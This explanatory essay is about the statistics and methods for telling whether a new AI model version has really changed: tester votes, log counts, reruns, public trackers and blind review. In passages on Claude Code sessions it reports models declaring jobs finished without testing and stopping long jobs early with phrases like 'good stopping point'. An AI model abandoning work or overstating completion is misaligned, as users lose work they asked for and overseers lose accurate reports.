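GPT-4.5 won about 57% of the time against GPT-4o in two of OpenAI's three comparisons. At that win rate, a majority of five people who each cast one vote would pick the wrong version more than a third of the time. Even a unanimous vote can happen by chance. If two versions are equally good, all five people will choose the same one 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). A company that asks five people to compare each of 20 new versions with an equally good old one should expect about one unanimous vote.

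A majority vote with a 63% chance of being right is better than a coin toss, so a team that must choose immediately and has no other evidence should follow it. If the majority is wrong, the team loses little, because users only slightly prefer the other version. But a version that wins 57% of comparisons may be much worse for a minority of users, so the team should look into specific complaints even when the vote is favourable.

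The five colleagues can collect 100 votes by judging 20 pairs of answers each. If these votes were independent, the team would have an 80% chance of detecting a win rate of 64%. But if everyone judges the same 20 pairs, one lucky answer can win five votes, so the team will learn more if each colleague judges answers to different requests.

### When testers make the same mistakes

Testers can also make the same mistakes because they do similar work, use the same harness or have heard the same rumour. If their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the average of n opinions is only as reliable as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent opinions. With five testers and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.7 independent opinions.

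The formula comes from setting two variances equal and solving for m. If each opinion has variance σ², the average of m independent opinions has variance σ²/m, and the average of n opinions whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ has variance (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Because ρ measures correlation between errors, agreement is not a problem in itself. Two testers who both report that the model deleted a file may both be right.

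If testers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of testers would be worth only two independent ones. Adding more engineers to a panel of five could therefore raise its value from 1.7 independent testers to 2 at most. Adding one colleague from customer support whose errors are uncorrelated with the engineers' could raise it to 2.7, if the team gives that colleague's opinion enough weight.

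Learning other people's answers makes opinions more alike. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students, who never spoke to each other, answered each question five times and earned money for accurate estimates. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's estimates for others, and nothing for the rest. When they could see others' answers, their estimates converged and they became more confident, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate.

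Individual students did benefit. The average squared error of individuals always equals the squared error of the group's average plus the spread of opinions, so if the spread shrinks while the group's error stays about the same, individuals must have moved closer to the truth on average. But someone who asked the whole group for advice would have learned little more than they could have after the first round, and might have mistaken the students' agreement for certainty.

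Researchers disagree about how general this result is. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) calls it surprising, because an earlier study found that feedback from other people made estimates more accurate. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), and concluded that neither a group's structure nor its initial estimates alone determine whether social influence helps.

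The order in which people speak may matter more. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* describes a laboratory experiment in which people took turns choosing between two answers, much as colleagues do when asked one after another what they think of a model. Frey and van de Rijt's *Appendix to “Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd”* gives the results for 25 questions that most people could answer correctly on their own. Over eight sessions, the majority was right 179 times out of 200 when people couldn't see earlier answers, but only 160 times when they could. Seeing earlier answers made individuals right more often, but the majority was wrong almost twice as often because a few early mistakes led others astray.

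The results were different for questions that most people got wrong on their own. Seeing earlier answers raised the share of correct majorities from 9% to 30% in online groups of 100, but made no difference in groups of 15. If most testers share a misconception, hearing from the one person who has the right answer could help them.

Discussion may also make testers more confident when they have learned nothing about the model. In *Diversity of opinions promotes herding in uncertain crowds* (2022), Navajas, Armand and colleagues analysed 114 groups of five people who privately estimated the prices of eight paintings, discussed four of them, and then privately estimated all eight again. Their estimates converged, especially in groups that had disagreed most at the start. Their confidence also rose, by about as much for the paintings they hadn't discussed as for those they had.

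It helps if testers write down their impressions before anyone speaks. If five independent testers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. If the other four follow whoever speaks first, the group is right only 70% of the time. Writing first doesn't remove errors the testers already share, such as those from a rumour they all heard.

### Noticing twenty things at once

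Testers who use a model freely may notice many things about its responses, such as length, tone, speed, formatting, caution and jokes. Suppose a tester pays attention to 20 features, and each has an independent 5% chance of seeming different even if the model hasn't changed. The chance that at least one seems different is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. With five such testers, it is more than 99%. So even without a real change, someone will almost always report one, and the report may be detailed and sincere.

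The calculation assumes that the features vary independently, but many don't. A longer answer, for example, will often also seem more cautious and better explained, so the true chance is somewhat lower. The 5% is also an assumption, but a team could measure the real figure by comparing identical versions.

Agreement between only two testers is weak evidence that a model has changed. Under the same assumptions, there is a 37% chance that at least two of five testers will independently report a change in the same feature when nothing has changed. The chance that at least three will do so is only about 2%. Three separate reports that the model has become curt are therefore good evidence, provided the testers hadn't already heard this from someone else.

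A single report can become good evidence if the team tests it on new answers, since rechecking the answers that suggested it would prove nothing. A tester who has noticed shorter replies, fewer jokes and more bullet points can choose one of these changes, then check for it in a new batch. That check involves one feature instead of 20, so the risk of a false alarm is back to 5%.

### One good answer can hide unreliability

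The best models now answer most simple questions correctly, so a tester who tries each question once will see few failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions came in groups of four close variants. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average for the same five models fell to 86%.

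The fall is smaller than it would be if failures were independent. In that case, a model with a 97% chance of getting each answer right would get 16 in a row only about 60% of the time. The real models did better because their failures were concentrated on particular questions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on one try and answered the same question correctly four times in a row 97.5% of the time. It got all 16 answers right in 92.4% of the groups.

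Testers learn almost nothing by asking a model like this the same question again, but they may find a failure by changing the question slightly. The variants changed details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Among the 12 best models, most groups of four variants with any failure had only one troublesome question. A tester with time for four tries will therefore usually learn more by trying four variants once each. Weaker models need repeats as well. GPT-6 Luna was right 74.8% of the time on one try but answered the same question correctly four times in a row only 60.9% of the time.

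Asking each question only once also makes models look more alike. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 percentage points below Astra on one try, but 29.4 points below when all 16 answers to a question had to be right, partly because it sometimes refused to answer. A tester who asked each model ten of these questions once would see both models get all ten right about a third of the time (0.978¹⁰ × 0.912¹⁰ ≈ 0.32).

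Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had caused at least one model to fail, so these models are probably more reliable in everyday use than on these questions. They also tested single answers without tools, and an agent that works through many steps has more chances to go wrong.

### Does it take months to judge a model?

A tester has time to try only a few long tasks. They can read 50 short answers in a morning, but may need half a day to judge whether an agent has redesigned part of a program well. Sean Goedecke, in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, argues that nobody knows how good a model is when it comes out. Benchmarks cover only a small part of real work, and companies have strong reasons to aim for high scores. Puzzles and drawings are quick to try but don't resemble real work. The remaining option is to give the model real problems, and people can judge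 its solutions only if they work on those problems themselves. Goedecke gives the example of GPT-5, which met a very negative general mood at launch, though three months later he preferred its derivative GPT-5-Codex for programming with agents.

His estimate can be checked with some arithmetic. Suppose each of five testers can judge two long jobs a day, and they divide the jobs equally between the old and new versions. If the versions finish shares a and b of their jobs, and m is the average of the two, the number of jobs needed per version is

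n = (1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)))² ÷ (a − b)²

This again gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Share of long jobs finished by the two versions | Jobs needed per version | Working days for five testers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 20 | 4 |
| 80% and 60% | 82 | 16 |
| 70% and 60% | 356 | 71 |
| 65% and 60% | about 1,470 | 294 |

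Goedecke is therefore about right for a difference of ten percentage points, which five testers would need more than three months to detect. They could detect a drop from 90% to 50% in less than a week. A person working alone, as he was, would need five times as long in every case. He was also asking a broader question, how good a model is for real work in general. A team often only needs to know whether a new version has a particular fault.

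His own experience is weaker evidence than the arithmetic. GPT-5-Codex came out after GPT-5, so he may have changed his mind partly because the model had changed. Many people who disliked GPT-5 at first were also upset about losing GPT-4o, which was unrelated to how well GPT-5 wrote code.

Long jobs magnify small differences in reliability, which partly makes up for their small number. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A version that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of its jobs, while one that gets 99.5% right will finish 61%. To detect the difference, testers would need to check about 4,700 individual steps from each version, but only 67 whole jobs. Real agents can often notice and fix their mistakes, which makes this effect smaller.

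Goedecke also argues that people can't easily judge a model that is smarter than they are. He would lose to a chess program from the early 1980s, so without an objective measure of chess ability, he couldn't tell that programs had improved since then. This is a serious problem for testers who read a model's reasoning and decide whether it sounds intelligent. It matters less when the result is easy to check. A weak player can compare two chess programs by having them play each other, and a programmer can test a program by running it, without understanding every line.

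How long testing takes therefore depends largely on how long each result takes to judge. The colleague's claim that the new version gives up on long jobs is quick to check, because anyone can see whether a job is finished. If the share of abandoned jobs has risen from 10% to 50%, the team could probably detect the increase by running 20 jobs on each version overnight. Finding out whether the finished jobs had become slightly worse would take much longer.

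## Checking an impression against logs and repeatable tests

Some remarks deserve more checking than a show of hands. At the Claude Code team's lunches, one comment is that a new model isn't testing its own work enough. Wu's team then looks for data that would confirm or refute it, according to StationLM's transcript. Another team could check the same remark by defining the behavior, counting how often it appears in logs, rerunning tasks, isolating the cause and judging the results blind. The later steps mostly take more work than the earlier ones, so it makes sense to stop once one of them settles the question.

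### Turning the remark into a count

To check whether the model tests its work enough, the team could count the sessions in which it edited code and then declared the job finished without running anything after its last edit. The team still has to decide whether compiling the program counts as a test, and whether every edit needs one. The Claude Code team faced the second question because its system prompt used to tell the model always to verify changes to what users see on the screen. Wu told Willison that her team softened the wording, because a user who wants a quick change to some text may not want a full check. If a team counts every untested edit as a failure, a model that has the judgement to skip unnecessary tests will look worse than one that always runs them.

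People usually discover such problems by reading what the model did. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) studied how developers grade a model's outputs. The developers needed criteria to grade, but grading also changed their minds about the criteria, which the paper calls "criteria drift". A team should therefore read some sessions before it writes a test. But if the team keeps changing its definition of a problem, it can end up with one that favours the result people expect. To prevent this, the team could read 20 sessions from each version with the version names hidden, fix the definition, and then count how often the problem occurs in sessions nobody has read.

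Reading the logs is sometimes enough to settle a complaint. For example, the model may have run the tests, but the program hid the commands from the colleague who complained. If the readers find nothing wrong, they may still have missed a fault, because one that occurs in 5% of sessions will be absent from a sample of 20 about 36% of the time.

### Counting in the logs

The count can mislead if people gave the two versions different work. Suppose the old version tested its work in 160 of 200 bug fixes and 20 of 100 text changes, or 60% overall. The new version did so in 80 of 100 bug fixes and 40 of 200 text changes, or 40% overall. Both versions tested 80% of bug fixes and 20% of text changes, so the overall rate fell only because people gave the new version more text changes and fewer bug fixes.

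Matching tasks by type is only a rough solution. In a Hacker News discussion copied by frontpage, a developer who runs a product built on language models points out that users who say they are repeating "the same task" may be working on a program that has grown more complicated over the past month. The developer also recalls announcing improvements before they had reached users, who immediately wrote in to praise the difference.

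If the versions test equally often within each type of task, the team can reasonably drop the claim that the model now tests less often. The colleague may still have noticed a real change, because the log shows that the model ran a test but not whether the test was any good. A model that used to open the web page it had changed might now run one trivial check, and the count would be the same.

### A user's analysis of 6,852 sessions

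Claude Code users tried to settle a similar question in April 2026. The complaint Stella Laurenzo of AMD filed that month used an analysis by the engineer Ben Vanik, according to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026). In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), Vanik had Claude analyse 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command. These logs seem to have been his own rather than a whole team's.

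To check the impression that Claude had become careless, the analysis used counts that anyone could repeat. One was the number of files Claude read for each edit, because a careful programmer reads the surrounding code before changing it.

| | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – Mar 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file Claude hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
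| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Differences this large make it very likely that the sessions really did change. It is harder to tell whether Claude changed or the work did. Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time in February, then expanded in early March to five to ten or more, across ten projects. Judging by the percentages, the first period contains only about 1,200 edits and the third about 15,000. Some logs are also missing. The report lists 5,608 user prompts in February but only 1,498 requests to the model, although each prompt should need at least one.

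Another of the report's figures is weaker evidence than it looks. Vanik wrote a script, called a stop hook, that searched Claude's messages for phrases such as "good stopping point" and made Claude continue when it found one. The script caught 173 of these phrases in the 17 days after March 8 and none before. But Vanik wrote it because Claude had started using such phrases, and he added each one after a specific incident. If the script didn't exist before March 8, it couldn't have caught anything then. It would be fairer to search the logs from both periods for the same phrases. Adding the script also changed the harness at about the date that separates the two periods.

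The analysis found signs of frustration in 5.8% of the user's prompts before March 8 and 9.8% after. Such counts can be wrong when people have agents start other agents, as Vanik did, because a log may record a model's message as if a person had typed it. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) warns of this, although a spot check of 100 messages from its most advanced user found no obvious mistakes. The logs from Vanik's team of agents would need a similar check.

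### What Anthropic's answers confirmed

In his report, Vanik attributed Claude's carelessness to shallower reasoning and linked the decline to an update that hid the reasoning from users. Boris Cherny, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, suggested that Claude might have treated hidden reasoning as missing when it read the stored logs.

The report had tried to estimate the length of the hidden reasoning from the signature on each block of reasoning, a string of characters that remains when the text is hidden. In 7,146 blocks with visible text, signature length and reasoning length had a correlation of 0.97. By this estimate, the typical block had shrunk by 67% by late February, before the update hid much of the text. The method is clever, but nobody outside Anthropic could check whether the correlation still held once the text was hidden.

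Cherny did confirm two changes that could have reduced reasoning. On February 9, a few days after the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code began letting the model decide how long to think, and in early March the default effort dropped to medium. Vanik answered that he had turned off the February feature and set the effort to maximum. If he used those settings throughout, neither change explains his results, but he doesn't say when he chose them.

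Anthropic later found in a postmortem that Claude Code had got worse in March and April, which supports the users' main complaint. But the postmortem doesn't explain most of Vanik's numbers. The earliest fault it lists began on March 4, and files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16. The new way of thinking, which the postmortem doesn't mention, arrived shortly before that drop. The steepest fall, from 21.8 to 6.3, came between the last days of January and the first week of February, before any of these changes. The launch of Opus 4.6 late that week may explain part of it, and so may a change in what Vanik was working on. Since the measure fell by two-thirds within what the report describes as the good period, a later fall doesn't by itself show that there was a fault.

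Vanik also suspected that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy. Anthropic denied to Axios that it had changed the default because of limited computing power. A user can't learn a company's motive from logs on their own computer, but Vanik could have tested the effect of the settings by restoring his code to its early February state, giving Claude the same prompts at high and medium effort, and comparing how much it read before editing.

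### Rerunning the same tasks

Reruns remove the biggest weakness of logs because both versions get identical work. The team in the example could pick 20 past tasks that clearly called for a test, run each one five times with each version, restoring the code to its original state before every run, and then compare the versions task by task. If the new version tests its work less often on 16 of the 20 tasks and more often on the other four, a split at least that uneven in either direction would happen by chance alone only about 1% of the time.

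To compare models in the same harness, the team has to manually keep the system prompt, tools, effort setting and Claude Code release the same. Claude Code now has a different system prompt for each model, as Wu told Willison, and the version for the newest models is 80% shorter, so switching models in the menu also switches the prompt.

If the two versions test their work about equally often over 200 runs, a large change on tasks like these is unlikely. The fault may still appear under conditions the reruns didn't cover, such as a long break, an unusual plug-in, or the fifth hour of a session. A useful last check is to ask the colleague for the exact session that prompted the remark and start from there. Cherny made a similar request in April, asking users for the IDs of bad sessions so that his team could tell a fault from normal variation.

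### Trackers that repeat a test every day

Outside groups can also rerun tasks. MarginLab has Claude Code attempt 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench-Pro, a collection of real software problems, and publishes the share it solves. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab as saying it has no ties to the companies whose models it tests. A tracker like this already has a baseline when people complain, which gives it an advantage over an investigation that starts afterward.

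In January 2026, the tracker showed a drop of about 4% over the past month, which led to a discussion on the front page of Hacker News. Ofir Press, who helped create the original SWE-bench, objected that running 50 tasks once a day was too little. He would use 300 tasks, run them five or ten times a day and average the scores. He added that some of the variation could come from things like overloaded servers. Other commenters replied that they wanted to measure exactly that, since customers get worse results whatever the reason. Variation from overloaded servers matters to someone deciding whether to rely on the product this week, but it makes it harder to tell whether the model changed.

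The tracker's own thresholds support Press on the daily figures. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the score has to move by about 13.8 points to count as significant with one day's 50 tasks, 4.8 points with a week's 350 and 2.3 points with four weeks' 1,400. A 4-point drop would therefore be too small to count as significant on a single day but large enough over four weeks. Daily testing at the usual 5% level also produces false alarms on about 18 days a year when nothing has changed, so people who check the chart only when they are annoyed with Claude will sometimes see a false alarm.

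MarginLab always uses the latest release of Claude Code and the best model available. This is the same combination customers get, but when scores drop, MarginLab can't tell whether the model or the harness caused it. Running an old release alongside the new one could help. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* plots two companies' products together. If both fall on the same day, the problem may be in the test.

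A tracker can also miss a change that users notice, because its score depends on automatic checks. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by AI and would have turned down many that the automatic checks accepted. The possible reasons included poor code quality and damage to other parts of the program. A model that stopped testing its work might still solve the same share of a tracker's tasks while causing more of these problems.

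### Removing causes one at a time

If the reruns confirm that the new version tests its work less, the team can look for the cause by undoing changes. Anthropic used this method to find the harmful limit on reply length. But that limit was harmful in combination with other changes to the prompt, and combinations are easy to miss. To look for them, the team could run its 20 tasks with every pairing of model and prompt and record how often the model tests its work.

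| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 78% |
| New model | 79% | 52% |

An engineer who starts with the old product and changes one thing at a time will find no fault with the new model or the new prompt. A colleague who starts with the new product will find that restoring the old model fixes the problem, and may blame the new model. Another may restore the old prompt instead and blame the new prompt. All three have tested correctly, but only the full table of four combinations shows that the new model and the new prompt work badly together.

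The search can end when restoring one setting brings testing back to its old level and removing the setting again makes testing drop. If no single change makes a difference, the cause may be a combination of changes or something outside the team's control, such as the servers. The drop may also be intended, for example if somebody softened "always verify" in the prompt. The team would then have to decide whether testing had dropped too far.

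### Judging the finished work blind

That decision depends on whether the work has got worse. To check, the team can show colleagues finished changes from both versions and ask whether they would accept each one. The colleagues don't see the version names or the record of how the model worked, because a missing test run in that record would reveal which version made the change. Someone also runs tests that the model never saw.

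If the new version's work is just as good, the colleague correctly noticed that it tests less but was mistaken in thinking it tests too little. The company may prefer the new behaviour because it is faster. Still, finding no difference is weak evidence about rare disasters. Ninety-nine untested changes may do no harm and the hundredth may delete a customer's data, so a team that handles valuable data might insist on testing even though the reviewers saw no difference.

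### Letting models look for the differences

Some researchers have also tried to automate the first step, in which a person notices a difference. VibeCheck (Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to read pairs of answers from two models and suggest traits that separate them, such as being friendlier or explaining too much. A panel of AI judges then scores new answers for each trait. In a comparison of Llama 3 with GPT-4, the traits correctly predicted which model had written an answer 80% of the time, but which answer people preferred only 61% of the time. The method is therefore more useful for finding what has changed than for judging whether the change is an improvement.

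Itzhak and colleagues point out that VibeCheck describes what users prefer on the whole, and different users want different things. They also mention a later, similarly named tool, Vibe Checker (Zhong and colleagues, 2025), which adds instructions to coding tasks and tests whether the model followed them. The tool covers only traits that a program can check, so it could test a rule about variable names but not whether an explanation is patronising.

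Itzhak and colleagues built a system that imitates a particular user. A model turns a short description, such as "I'm a novice Python student", into a profile of what the person would ask and what they would value in an answer. The system rewrites standard programming problems the way that person might pose them. Two models answer, and a program tests their code. If only one answer works, it wins. Otherwise, AI judges compare the answers from the user's point of view on seven qualities, such as clarity and tone, and the profile determines how much each quality counts. The judges see every pair in both orders, because models can favour whichever answer comes first.

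The researchers wrote four profiles and compared four pairs of models. The table gives some of the first model's win rates on one set of problems.

| Models and user | Original problems | Rewritten for the user | Neutral rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, beginner | 9% | 94% | 8% |
| GPT-5.1 against GPT-OSS-20B, intermediate learner | 1% | 55% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1 against GPT-OSS-20B, AI researcher | 8% | 43% | 10% |
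| GPT-5.1 against GPT-OSS-20B, advanced developer | 91% | 58% | 93% |
| Qwen3-32B against Qwen3-14B, advanced developer | 38% | 54% | 40% |

After reading the answers, the researchers suggested why the intermediate learner switched from GPT-OSS-20B to GPT-5.1. On the original problems, GPT-5.1 often gives a short solution, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20B explains at length like a tutor. The rewritten problems probably made it clearer that the user wanted explanations, and GPT-5.1 adapted. Neutral rewording changed little. It moved one result across 50%, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 53% to 45% against the much smaller Gemma 3 4B for the intermediate learner. The flips therefore came from what the rewrites added. But the rewrites changed the length, context and requested style together, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

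It is also uncertain whether real beginners would agree. Six graduate students checked some of the verdicts and agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time on the original problems. The researchers had selected short comparisons on which at least two AI judges agreed, so this figure probably overstates the agreement. Only eight of the 32 comparisons used rewritten problems, agreement on those was lower, and Itzhak and colleagues call the result inconclusive. The human check is therefore weakest for the rewritten problems, where the preferences flipped. GPT-5.1 had also rewritten problems and judged contests in which it competed. The researchers found mostly similar trends when Qwen3-32B did the rewriting, which makes it less likely that the results came from GPT-5.1 writing questions that favored it.

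The system in its present form would not help check the remark about testing, because each model gets one message and writes one answer, with no chance to run its code. A model that never tests its work therefore looks the same as one that always does. The researchers also left out stability and ran each prompt only once. A team could still borrow the idea of the profiles to vary the tasks in its reruns, since a model may do a different amount of testing for a beginner who never mentions tests than for an expert who asks for them.

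### Ten good evaluations

Once a team has confirmed and fixed a fault, it can keep the reruns as a permanent test. Wu thinks ten great evaluations are enough to be useful, because they show a team its goal, its progress and what is missing. According to StationLM's transcript, when a feature needs a clearer definition, she often gives her colleagues about five evaluations, along with instructions for running them, a list of the ones the product passes, and the prompt that raised the success rate.

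To check the remark about testing, a set of ten tasks could include seven that call for a test and three that don't, such as correcting a spelling mistake in a comment. Without those three, a model that runs every test after every edit would get full marks, even though the needless tests would annoy users. At least one of the seven should contain a bug that only a proper test reveals, so that the model can't pass them all by running something trivial.

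A fixed test can miss problems that nobody has noticed before. Wu told Willison that her team's evaluations of behaviour don't cover everything, though the team widens them after failures. When a faulty change causes an incident, the team adds it to the tests for its automated code reviewer, so that later versions of the reviewer have to catch it. Anthropic tried this with the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning. Given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. This is encouraging, but a reviewer that flags every change would have found it too, so the tests also need to include harmless changes.

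Adding old faults to the tests can't reveal a new kind of fault, so somebody has to keep reading sessions without a particular question in mind. A team might read ten random sessions from each new version, including some that nobody complained about, and write down anything odd. Most of the notes won't turn out to be useful, but one may identify a new fault worth counting.
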